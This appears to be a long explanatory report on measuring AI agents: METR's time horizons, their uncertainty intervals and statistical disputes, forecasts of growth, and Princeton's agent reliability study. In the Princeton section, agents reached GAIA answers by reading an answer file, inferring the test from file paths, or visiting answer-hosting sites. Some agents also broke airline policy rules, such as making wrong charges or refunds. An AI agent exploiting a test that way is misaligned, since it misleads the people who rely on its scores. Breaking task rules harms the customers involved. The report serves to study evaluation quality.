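Horizons differ widely between kinds of task. METR found horizons in mathematics to be similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of the models' poor vision. METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. In some collections of tasks, length may be a poor guide to difficulty. When OpenAI tested models on real freelance programming jobs, their success rate did not correlate with the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes.

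METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when their work was scored as a whole rather than by automatic checks.

Missing information also makes many short tasks hard to hand over. In Epoch AI's example, most emails take much less than an hour to write, and a model can produce a good one in seconds. But to answer a message about a possible job, the model would need to know whether the user wants the job and when they are free to talk. An agent without this information can fail at a five-minute task that is well within its horizon.

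Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work a firm can automate. The agent may need help half as often, but METR's researcher expects the remaining failures to be more complicated, so each takes a person longer to fix.

### Which threshold matters

People who are sceptical of the 50% figure are usually thinking of work where failures are expensive or hard to spot. A METR researcher who helped create the measure says some of these tasks are not worth automating below a 98% success rate. Epoch AI argues that real tasks often require 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example, but admits that the right figure in general is unclear. On the logistic curve, GPT-5's horizon would be under four minutes at 95% and a little over one minute at 98%.

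In some research, by contrast, a much lower success rate is enough. If a program can check a proof, it doesn't matter whether the agent found it on the first attempt or the fiftieth, as long as the failed attempts are cheap to run. An agent that solved one in ten important open problems would be very valuable. Even the 50% horizon is too strict for such work, because it excludes tasks the agent completes only occasionally.

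More attempts, though, would probably not have helped GPT-5 with the roughly one-third of tasks near its 50% horizon that it failed every time.

Both positions seem right for the kind of work they address. As with the choice between pass@k and pass^k, which one applies depends mostly on whether the user can easily recognise a good result. The 50% horizon is a reasonable way for METR to track progress in capability, but a poor guide to what work a firm can leave to an agent without checking the results.

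### Comparing agents with people

Another objection to strict thresholds is that people fail too. METR's human testers often failed at tasks of an hour or more. If nobody expects a person to succeed 99% of the time, it may be unfair to expect it of an agent.

These testers were probably less reliable than employees would be. Epoch AI notes that many of the testers' failures had causes that don't apply to AI models, such as interruptions, boredom or lack of the right expertise. The pay also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up early and move on to a task where they expected to earn more.

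One alternative to a fixed threshold is to find the range of task lengths over which an agent is more reliable than the human testers. A logistic curve becomes a straight line if one plots the logarithm of the odds of success against the logarithm of the task length. The agent's line has some height α and slope β, and the testers' line has a height α_h and slope β_h. The two lines cross where

ln t = (α − α_h) / (β − β_h)

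The agents were more reliable than the human testers on short tasks, but their success fell more steeply with length, so the crossing point is the longest task on which an agent does at least as well as the testers. For GPT-5 it was about four and a half hours, twice its 50% horizon. GPT-5 matched the testers at that length with a success rate of only about 37%, according to its own curve.

By this measure, progress looked much faster. The crossing point doubled about every 1.9 months, compared with seven months for the 50% horizon over the same period. With Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, the crossing point jumped to 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

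This absurd figure comes from the bottom of the fraction, because Opus 4.5's slope was almost the same as the testers'. When two lines are nearly parallel, a tiny change in either can move their crossing point a long way. If better-motivated people would have done about twice as well on METR's longest tasks, the crossing point for Opus 4.5 falls to 36 minutes. This second calculation uses the same agent results and changes only the assumption about the people.

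An agent can also score higher by failing more often on short tasks, because those failures flatten its curve and can push the crossing point further out. Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models, which probably contributed to its very high score.

Extending the human curve to very long tasks is also unreliable. It implies that people would succeed at only about 3% of month-long tasks, but none of the tasks METR timed was longer than 30 hours. People on month-long projects can usually ask colleagues for help and adjust the plan as they go, which METR's testers could not do in the same way.

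So the existing data support the claim that agents outperformed METR's testers on short tasks, but they can't establish how far that advantage extends. A firm that wants to know whether an agent is as reliable as its own staff would do better to measure both on the same work. For the 1,000 invoices a week, that means comparing the agent with the clerk who already enters them. The clerk knows the suppliers and has no reason to rush one invoice to reach a better-paid one.

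## What the uncertainty bands allow one to conclude

METR estimates time horizons from a few hundred tasks, and a different set would have given different figures. It therefore publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values plausible given the measurements. For three of the strongest models it measured between late 2025 and May 2026, the top of that range is 6 to 12 times the bottom. Even these intervals account only for chance in which tasks METR tested and how the attempts turned out, not for errors in the human completion times or the choice of curve fitted to the results.

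### How METR makes an interval

METR calculates its uncertainty intervals by bootstrapping, which imitates having tested a different set of tasks. Its 228 tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks. A program draws families at random, allowing repeats, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It starts with families because ten similar tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones. The program then draws in the same way from the tasks in each chosen family and from the attempts at each chosen task, fits a success curve to the resulting sample, and calculates the 50% horizon. It repeats this process many times, and the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

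| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 h to 66 h | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | 6 |

For earlier models, the interval usually ran from about half the estimate to about twice it. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original study, wrote in METR's January 2026 note that the true horizon of Opus 4.5 could as easily be three and a half hours as six and a half.

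The intervals widened because the models fail too few of the tasks. To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks that the agent fails and many that it completes. According to Cotra, the collection had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The point where its curve falls to 50% therefore depends on a handful of failures. When a draw leaves those tasks out, the curve barely falls within the tested range and crosses 50% far beyond it. When a draw includes them twice, the crossing can't move back very far, because Opus 4.6 completes most of the shorter tasks. This is why the top of the interval is more than five times the estimate, while the bottom is a little under half of it.

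None of METR's tasks took longer than 30 hours, so the upper limits of 66 and 55 hours come from extending the curve past the data. The lower limits are better supported by the data. Mythos Preview was at or beyond the limit of what the tasks could reliably measure, and METR gave only a minimum for it, so its apparently tighter interval doesn't mean that its estimate is more precise than the other two.

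Adding tasks narrows the intervals, but only until models improve. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This narrowed the intervals for the models of the time. The table's estimate for Opus 4.5 predates the change and its estimate for Opus 4.6 follows it, but the interval for Opus 4.6 is just as wide because that stronger model could complete nearly all the new tasks too.

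Small numbers of tasks made estimates less reliable even when horizons were short. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, criticizes people for drawing large conclusions about AI progress from just 14 samples. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours long, give or take 15 points, although METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed every task between two and four hours long, which lowered the whole curve.

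### The longer tasks of November 2026

The reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. That figure would have been pure extrapolation on the old task collection, but METR added longer tasks in November, so it can now be based on tasks of about that length.

The new tasks don't remove the other sources of doubt. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising with length at the same rate beyond 30 hours. Difficulty might level off for a while or rise steeply, and the usual checks on METR's straight-line model would not detect the change.

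A task's length also becomes less clearly defined. Cotra argues that several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but that they can work in parallel on parts of most month-long software projects. If agents could divide work as well as people do, agents that reliably completed two-week tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because everyone on a project benefits from understanding all of it. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

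The update also included work that calls for judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America reports. Even a narrow interval for the horizon on automatically checked tasks does not cover such work.

### Why nobody can measure a 99% horizon yet

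Suppose an agent completes n varied tasks without a single failure. Its true failure rate, f, may still be above zero, since an agent that fails occasionally can have a lucky run. The chance of such a run is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An agent that completes 30 tasks out of 30 could still be failing 10% of the time. To show that it fails less than 1% of the time, it needs about 300 successes in a row, which matches METR's estimate of about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length. Ten bands of task length would require about 3,000 tasks. Completing all 31 of METR's tasks of eight hours or more would show only that an agent succeeds on at least about 90% of such tasks.

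Three hundred tasks is also the minimum, and it is enough only if the agent completes all of them. An agent that fails one task in 200 meets the 99% standard, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. A test that allows one failure needs about 475 tasks to support the same conclusion, and one that allows two needs about 630. Each additional nine in the standard multiplies these numbers by ten, so 99.9% requires at least 3,000 tasks and 99.999% at least 300,000.

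Running fewer tasks several times each is not a substitute for running more tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Fifty tasks with six attempts each give 300 results but may not include the one kind of task the agent would fail.

The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults, as the previous section explained. If one task in 1,000 were broken, a set of 300 would have a 26% chance of containing at least one broken task. A faulty scoring program can also pass bad work, which would hide the rare failures the test is meant to find.

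### Errors that the intervals leave out

Until 3 March 2026, METR fitted its curves with a penalty for steep slopes. Such penalties, called regularisation, are often used to keep a model from fitting noise, but this one was a mistake. It made every curve slightly too flat, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered most 80% horizons. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's March 2026 note. Bootstrapping could not have revealed the mistake, because the program applied the same penalty to every draw.

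Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR and wrote the note, then tested other choices that METR could reasonably have made. The results for Opus 4.6 were the most sensitive to these choices because it was closest to the limit of the tasks. The table uses the note's figures, some of them calculated back from percentages.

| How one analyses Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
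| METR's corrected method | 12 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h | over 2 h |
| Giving all models the same slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min |
| Allowing for errors in the human times | 7 h 40 min | 1 h 15 min |
| Using only METR's private tasks | 7 h 10 min | 50 min |
| Using only private tasks and allowing for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min | 1 h |

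All the alternatives lower the 50% horizon, and most raise the 80% horizon. They stay within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, though the last one barely does.

The second row is the strangest, because better results produce a shorter horizon. As the previous section noted, a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so removing those failures shortens the horizon.

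The private tasks matter because METR has published about 15% of its collection, and a developer could in principle have trained a model on the published tasks. Leaving those out changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10% for most models. For Opus 4.6 it cuts the horizon by 40%, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.6 always solved and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the published tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised these problems. Barry thinks the high scores are probably real and sees them as an example of how much a few tasks can change the result.

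The human times are also uncertain, though METR's program treats them as exact. Barry estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of three of the true length in only 80% of cases, and that an expert's guess is within a factor of four about as often. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times tend to include those whose times METR has overestimated. A model that solves them gets credit for longer work than it did. Barry added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by about a third, but the method is very imprecise. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the result ranged from no change to an increase of 150%.

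In late November ErnestScribbler took a different approach to the same problem and carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, which widened the models' intervals by only 14%. Such random errors matter less than a consistent one. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts also raises the horizons by more than a quarter, as the previous section described, which would offset much of Barry's reduction. Neither analysis gives much reason to prefer a figure far from METR's or to trust METR's to within a few hours.

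Barry still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, and the figures for Opus 4.6 support this. Changing the method lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to between five and nine, while chance in the selection of tasks could put it anywhere from five to 66 hours.

### The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes

For some older models, the choice of curve affected the estimates more than sampling error did. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. Their main method comes from educational testing. It uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty, as examiners do with students and questions. They then compared each task's estimated difficulty with the time it takes humans, using a flexible curve instead of METR's straight line.

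Because of the flat stretch described in the previous section, a rise in the horizon from three minutes to 30 represents much less progress than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold. On tasks of any length, a model with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a four-minute horizon.

Six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, had horizons between two and 15 minutes. With the flexible curve, some of their 50% horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals. An interval is reliable only if the curve behind it has roughly the right shape, and METR's curve did not in this range. The strongest models' success curves hardly changed, so the finding has little effect on their 50% horizons. It mainly affects the historical trend, because some of the growth when horizons were a few minutes long was smaller than it looks.

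The evidence for the flat stretch comes from all the models combined. For most individual models, the improvement in prediction was too small to distinguish from chance.

Nguyen and Fithian also charted the models' estimated abilities without factoring in how long tasks take humans. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's figures may therefore measure general ability on software tasks better than they measure the length of task a model can complete.

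### The dispute over 80% horizons

METR reads its 80% horizons off the same two-parameter curve as its 50% horizons. In February, Moss (2026) argued in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* that the 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long.

Tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, so an 80% horizon can be defined in two ways. What Moss calls the typical horizon is the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty. The marginal horizon is the length at which the agent's average success rate is 80% on tasks picked at random, easy and hard alike. The marginal horizon is more useful to somebody handing over work, who can't choose to receive only typical tasks.

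An invented example shows why the two definitions differ. Suppose three tasks have the same length, and the agent has an 80% chance of completing the one of middle difficulty, which is odds of 4 to 1. Its odds are 16 times better on the easy task and 16 times worse on the hard one. Its chances on those two are then 98% and 20%, and the average over the three tasks is only 66%. The easy task can't raise the average much because 80% is already close to 100%. The tasks would have to be shorter for the average to reach 80%. If the chance on the middle task is 50%, the other two are 94% and 6%, so the average is still 50% and the two definitions agree.

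Moss's model estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical 80% horizon at 21 minutes and its marginal 80% horizon at 48 seconds. METR's estimate was 15 minutes. For the best models at the time of the post, the marginal horizon was about six minutes. Moss thought METR's method measured the typical horizon and was therefore far too optimistic.

Kwa and Barry replied under the post that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task, so failures on unusually hard tasks flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon. Moss accepted that METR was not measuring the typical horizon but doubted that it was measuring the marginal one, because METR never explicitly averages over tasks of different difficulty.

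Barry had built a similar model that did average over difficulty, and its 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suggested that the gap came from tasks that METR had never timed. If an expert guesses that a task takes an hour and it takes four, the task looks surprisingly hard for its estimated length. Moss's model treats this as a real difference in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Barry calculated the horizons using only tasks with measured human times. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap.

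Later results make a tenfold error look unlikely. In the March note, Barry also estimated the success rate of Opus 4.6 from tasks of similar length, without assuming a shape for the curve. This estimate includes easy and hard tasks in whatever proportion they occur, and it gave an 80% horizon of a little over an hour, about the same as METR's. Nguyen and Fithian's main model averages over task difficulty, as Moss recommends, and its curve for the strongest models is nearly the same as an ordinary logistic curve. It is still quite possible that METR's 80% horizons are off by a factor of two, and Barry's tests suggest that they are more likely to be too short than too long.

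### Comparing models

The published intervals of two models can overlap widely even when one is clearly better. To calculate these intervals, METR draws tasks separately for each model. But all the models attempt much the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would raise all their horizons together. The uncertainty about which of two models is ahead is therefore somewhat smaller than the intervals suggest. Kwa still sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

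Even a large gap between two models' horizons can be misleading. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the 50% horizon rose from about five hours to 12, which would mean that horizons were doubling every two months. On the private tasks alone, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about seven hours, and the doubling time calculated from the same two models is more than four months.

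In January Cotra guessed that the best 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The estimate for Opus 4.6 led Cotra to raise this to over 100 hours in March. The figure reported in November, about a working week, is between the two guesses, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

### How fast the horizons are growing

The rate of growth is much better established than any single model's horizon. If METR's human times were all double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time would be the same. If the horizons were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, or about one and a quarter doublings, then at recent rates models would reach a given level about five months earlier or later than METR's figures suggest.

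The wide range of task lengths also helps in estimating the growth rate, since the longest task is about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. According to METR's January note, GPT-2, from 2019, could have had a horizon of half a second or three seconds without changing the slope much. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Nguyen and Fithian revise several models' horizons considerably but don't dispute the growth.

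An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would affect new models more than old ones. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and the horizons have grown faster than its chart shows. Another researcher at METR, Tom Cunningham, points out that METR never timed people on most of the longer tasks. If the experts' estimates of those times were consistently too high or too low, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

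### Exponential or faster

Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, and faster than exponential if it keeps shrinking. METR's original study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once the training method behind the recent gains took up a large share of developers' computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. Faisal gives the same rate for November 2026, so there was no sign of the slowdown by then.

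Growth may have changed from one steady rate to a faster one around 2024, or it may have been accelerating all along. Moss fitted several growth curves to METR's data and found that they described the past about equally well. Kwa objected that results going back to 2019 would rule some of them out, but when Moss added the older results that METR had published, the curves still fit nearly equally well. Their forecasts differ much more, as this table of average predicted dates and 95% ranges shows.

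| Shape of growth | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law, which can bend either way | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Steadily accelerating | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |

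A fourth curve, which eventually levels off, fitted the data as well as the others and almost never reached either threshold. Moss adds that all the ranges are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact. The dispute over 80% horizons matters less for forecasts. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays the one-month horizon by 11 to 20 months, depending on the growth curve.

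Some evidence of acceleration comes from a measure other than time horizons. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic's models that used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score without converting it to human time. Since October 2025 the models had improved at about twice the rate of the preceding year and a half, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The whole interval is above one, so the speed-up is probably real, at least at Anthropic. But a single step up to a faster steady rate would produce the same result as continuous acceleration, and only continuous acceleration would justify the earliest dates in the table.

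## Consistency across repeated attempts at the same task

An agent with a success rate of 80% may have an 80% chance of completing each task, or it may always complete 80% of the tasks and always fail the rest. A time horizon doesn't distinguish between the two, because METR's curve gives only the average success rate at each task length.

Real agents fall somewhere between getting the same result every time they attempt a task and having the same chance of success on every task. METR ran GPT-5 six times on each task. Among tasks near its 50% horizon, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. If it had had an even chance of success on each of these tasks, all six attempts would have ended the same way on only about 3% of them.

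Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models and 228 tasks. When a model attempted a task several times, the results were unanimous in 83% of cases. If attempts were independent and a task's length determined the chance of success, only about 60% would have been unanimous. (Even that figure is high because many tasks are far too easy or too hard for a given model.)

Part of the excess arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian also allow for correlation between a model's attempts at the same task when the task's difficulty is known, because one number for the task and one for the model don't fully predict how well that model will do on that task. For example, a model may happen to be good at using the software library that a task needs, which makes the task easy for that model but not for an equally capable one.

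Six identical results on a task are weak evidence that an agent will always get that result. An agent with a 39% chance of completing the task would fail six times in a row about 5% of the time.

### How correlation changes the arithmetic

The correlation between attempts, ρ, measures where an agent lies between the two extremes. It is 0 if every task has the same chance of success, and 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. Nguyen and Fithian use a standard model for such data, the beta-binomial, in which each task has its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution. If the average success rate is μ, and φ = (1 − ρ)/ρ, then

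pass^k = μφ/φ × (μφ + 1)/(φ + 1) × … × (μφ + k − 1)/(φ + k − 1)

Each fraction is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, given that all the earlier ones did. With an average success rate of 80% and a correlation of 0.5, φ is 1 and the chance of eight successes in a row is

0.8/1 × 1.8/2 × 2.8/3 × … × 7.8/8 ≈ 0.56

The first attempt has an 80% chance of success. If it succeeds, the second has a 90% chance, because the task is probably one of those the agent does well. After seven successes, the eighth attempt has a 97.5% chance. The same calculation for failures gives a 4% chance that all eight attempts fail, so pass@8 is 96%.

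| Correlation between attempts | All eight succeed (pass^8) | At least one succeeds (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | over 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 71% | 88% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

When an agent's attempts at the same task are correlated, its results are more predictable but retries are less useful. At a correlation of 0.5, a second attempt after one failure succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 80% if attempts were independent. The chance of success on the next attempt falls to 20% after three failures and 10% after seven. A firm that can recognise a good result cheaply should therefore let the agent try a few times and then give the task to a person.

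The formula can also be used to estimate the correlation between attempts from an agent's success rate on single attempts and the share of tasks it solved every time. The table gives these estimates for GPT-4o on τ-bench's retail tasks, the two models that Li and colleagues ran 20 times on business tasks, and GPT-5 on tasks near its horizon (assuming an average success rate of 50%).

| Agent | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved every time | Estimated correlation | Chance that a retry works after one failure |
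|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 25% (8 attempts) | 0.42 | 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57% | 18% (20 attempts) | 0.50 | 28% |
| GPT-5 | about 50% | about 33% (6 attempts) | 0.70 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 48% (20 attempts) | 0.76 | 16% |

These estimates assume that the beta distribution is about the right shape. They suggest that most of the gap in reliability between Opus and Kimi comes from correlation, not from Opus's higher success rate. With its own success rate but Opus's correlation, Kimi would have solved about 37% of the tasks every time, instead of 18%. Opus's failures are concentrated in tasks it almost never completes, so a firm could learn not to give it those tasks.

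Correlation also limits what repeated testing can reveal about an agent's average success rate. For that purpose, n attempts at one task are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts at different tasks. At a correlation of 0.5, six attempts are worth about 1.7. Repeated attempts are still the only way to measure consistency.

### The Princeton study

The most detailed study of consistency is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 Princeton University paper by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues. They argue that reliability has several parts, as engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long recognised. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

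The models attempted two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that each have a single correct answer and require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The second was the airline half of τ-bench. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness set to zero where the developer allowed it. The researchers then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with a 20% chance of injected tool faults, and with changes to data formats and tool names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules.

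The study turns these results into twelve measures in four groups. All run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Group | Measure | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| | Mix of actions | How similar the kinds of action are from one attempt to the next |
| | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is |
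| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy (at most 1) |
| | Environment | The same ratio when formats and tool names change |
| | Wording | The same ratio when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success had higher confidence than a failure |
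| | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent broke no rules |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity on tasks where it did break one |

Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. They repeated the same kinds of action more consistently than the same order of actions. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order. Costs also varied widely between attempts at the same GAIA question. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task.

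Most agents coped well with tool faults, which fits Kraishan's finding that agents usually notice explicit error messages. On Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 for robustness to faults. Their scores for reworded instructions ranged from 0.66 to 1. Rewording hurt performance less on τ-bench, possibly because the agent has only a few valid actions there. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the question can lead the agent to run a different web search.

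**Predictability.** Recent models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they had not become better at telling their likely successes from their likely failures. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which tasks will fail. For example, Princeton's *Provider* page for Google shows that calibration on GAIA rose from 0.63 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

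A firm that wants to check only the least certain jobs needs discrimination more than calibration. If an agent's confidence scores are too high but rank the jobs correctly, the firm can still have a person check the half with the lowest scores. Even this would not have worked for most agents on τ-bench, because their accuracy barely improved when the researchers left out low-confidence tasks.

The newest models broke far fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but their τ-bench scores for some agents look worse than that. GPT-5.5's harm score of 0.40 means its violations averaged 0.6 in severity, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. That average comes from only about five cases, because GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its attempts.

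### The leaderboard and its corrections

The researchers keep their results online in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which ranks the 15 agents by an overall reliability score averaged over the two tests. The scores range from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.87 for the top-ranked agent, while accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%. The most accurate agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash, ranks third for reliability.

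The final version also corrects the formula for outcome consistency. In the preprint, any task with mixed results scored zero, so four successes in five attempts scored the same as an even split. Under the corrected formula, four in five scores 0.36.

The team also found three ways agents could get the answers to GAIA. A file in a folder they could open contained the correct answer, some file paths revealed the name of the test, and agents sometimes went straight to websites that host the answers. Princeton removed the first two and blocked common answer sites. It also fixed software faults, one of which had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. A fault like that would make an agent look very consistent, because the agent would fail the same tasks every time.

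Errors in the tasks also distort predictability scores. When an agent solves a task confidently and a faulty answer key marks it wrong, the agent looks overconfident. Leaving out τ-bench's 24 faulty tasks raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 53% to 72% and its predictability score from 0.56 to 0.78.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly during two years of rapid progress in capability. Across the 15 agents on the leaderboard, the overall reliability score has a correlation of about 0.92 with accuracy, which suggests that this score is not independent of raw accuracy, although they say their measures are.

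Most of the link between accuracy and the overall reliability score comes from predictability. Across the agents, accuracy correlates at about 0.93 with predictability, 0.54 with consistency and 0.31 with robustness. The overall score is the average of these three. Predictability, a third of the total, is the Brier score of the confidence an agent reports when asked. Outcome consistency, the measure closest to what most people mean by reliability, counts for a ninth. The score leaves out safety so that a good average can't hide rare but serious violations.

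An agent can raise its Brier score by succeeding more often, without getting better at recognizing its own mistakes. An agent that always says it is 90% confident would score 0.35 if it succeeded on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%. The table compares this hypothetical agent with the scores in Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

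| Agent on τ-bench | Accuracy | Calibration | Calibration if always "90%" | Brier score | Brier score if always "90%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The match is close enough that rising accuracy alone could explain nearly all the improvement in calibration between these three models. GPT-5.5's confidence does separate its successes from its failures a little better than the imaginary agent's, with a discrimination score of 0.72, against 0.57 for GPT-5.2. On GAIA, rising accuracy cannot explain all the improvement in calibration. The leading agent there had a calibration score of 0.97 with an accuracy of 68.5%, and always reporting 90% confidence would have scored 0.79 at that accuracy.

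Outcome consistency depends on accuracy in a different way, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, although Haiku answered 13% of the questions correctly and Gemini 79%. If successes were completely random, Haiku would still have scored about 0.64, while an agent with 50% accuracy would have scored about 0.20. Low accuracy may therefore explain some of the apparent consistency of small models.

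To remove this effect, one can convert the scores into the correlation between attempts used earlier in this section. With many attempts per task, the two are related by

outcome consistency = 1 − 4μ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ)

The next table applies this to GAIA, with a correction for having only five attempts per task.

| Agent on GAIA | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
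| Claude 3 Haiku | 13% | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63% | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79% | 0.84 | 0.70 |

Accuracy rose by about 30 points between the two GPT models and between the two Gemini Flash models, but the correlation hardly changed. This supports Rabanser and colleagues' claim, at least when consistency is measured separately from accuracy.

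Someone who hands work to an agent wants to know what share of tasks it will complete every time, and that share has grown quickly. Under the beta-binomial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash would answer about 29% of GAIA's questions correctly on all five of five attempts, and Gemini 3.5 Flash about 68%. This measure, called pass^5, rose more than accuracy did.

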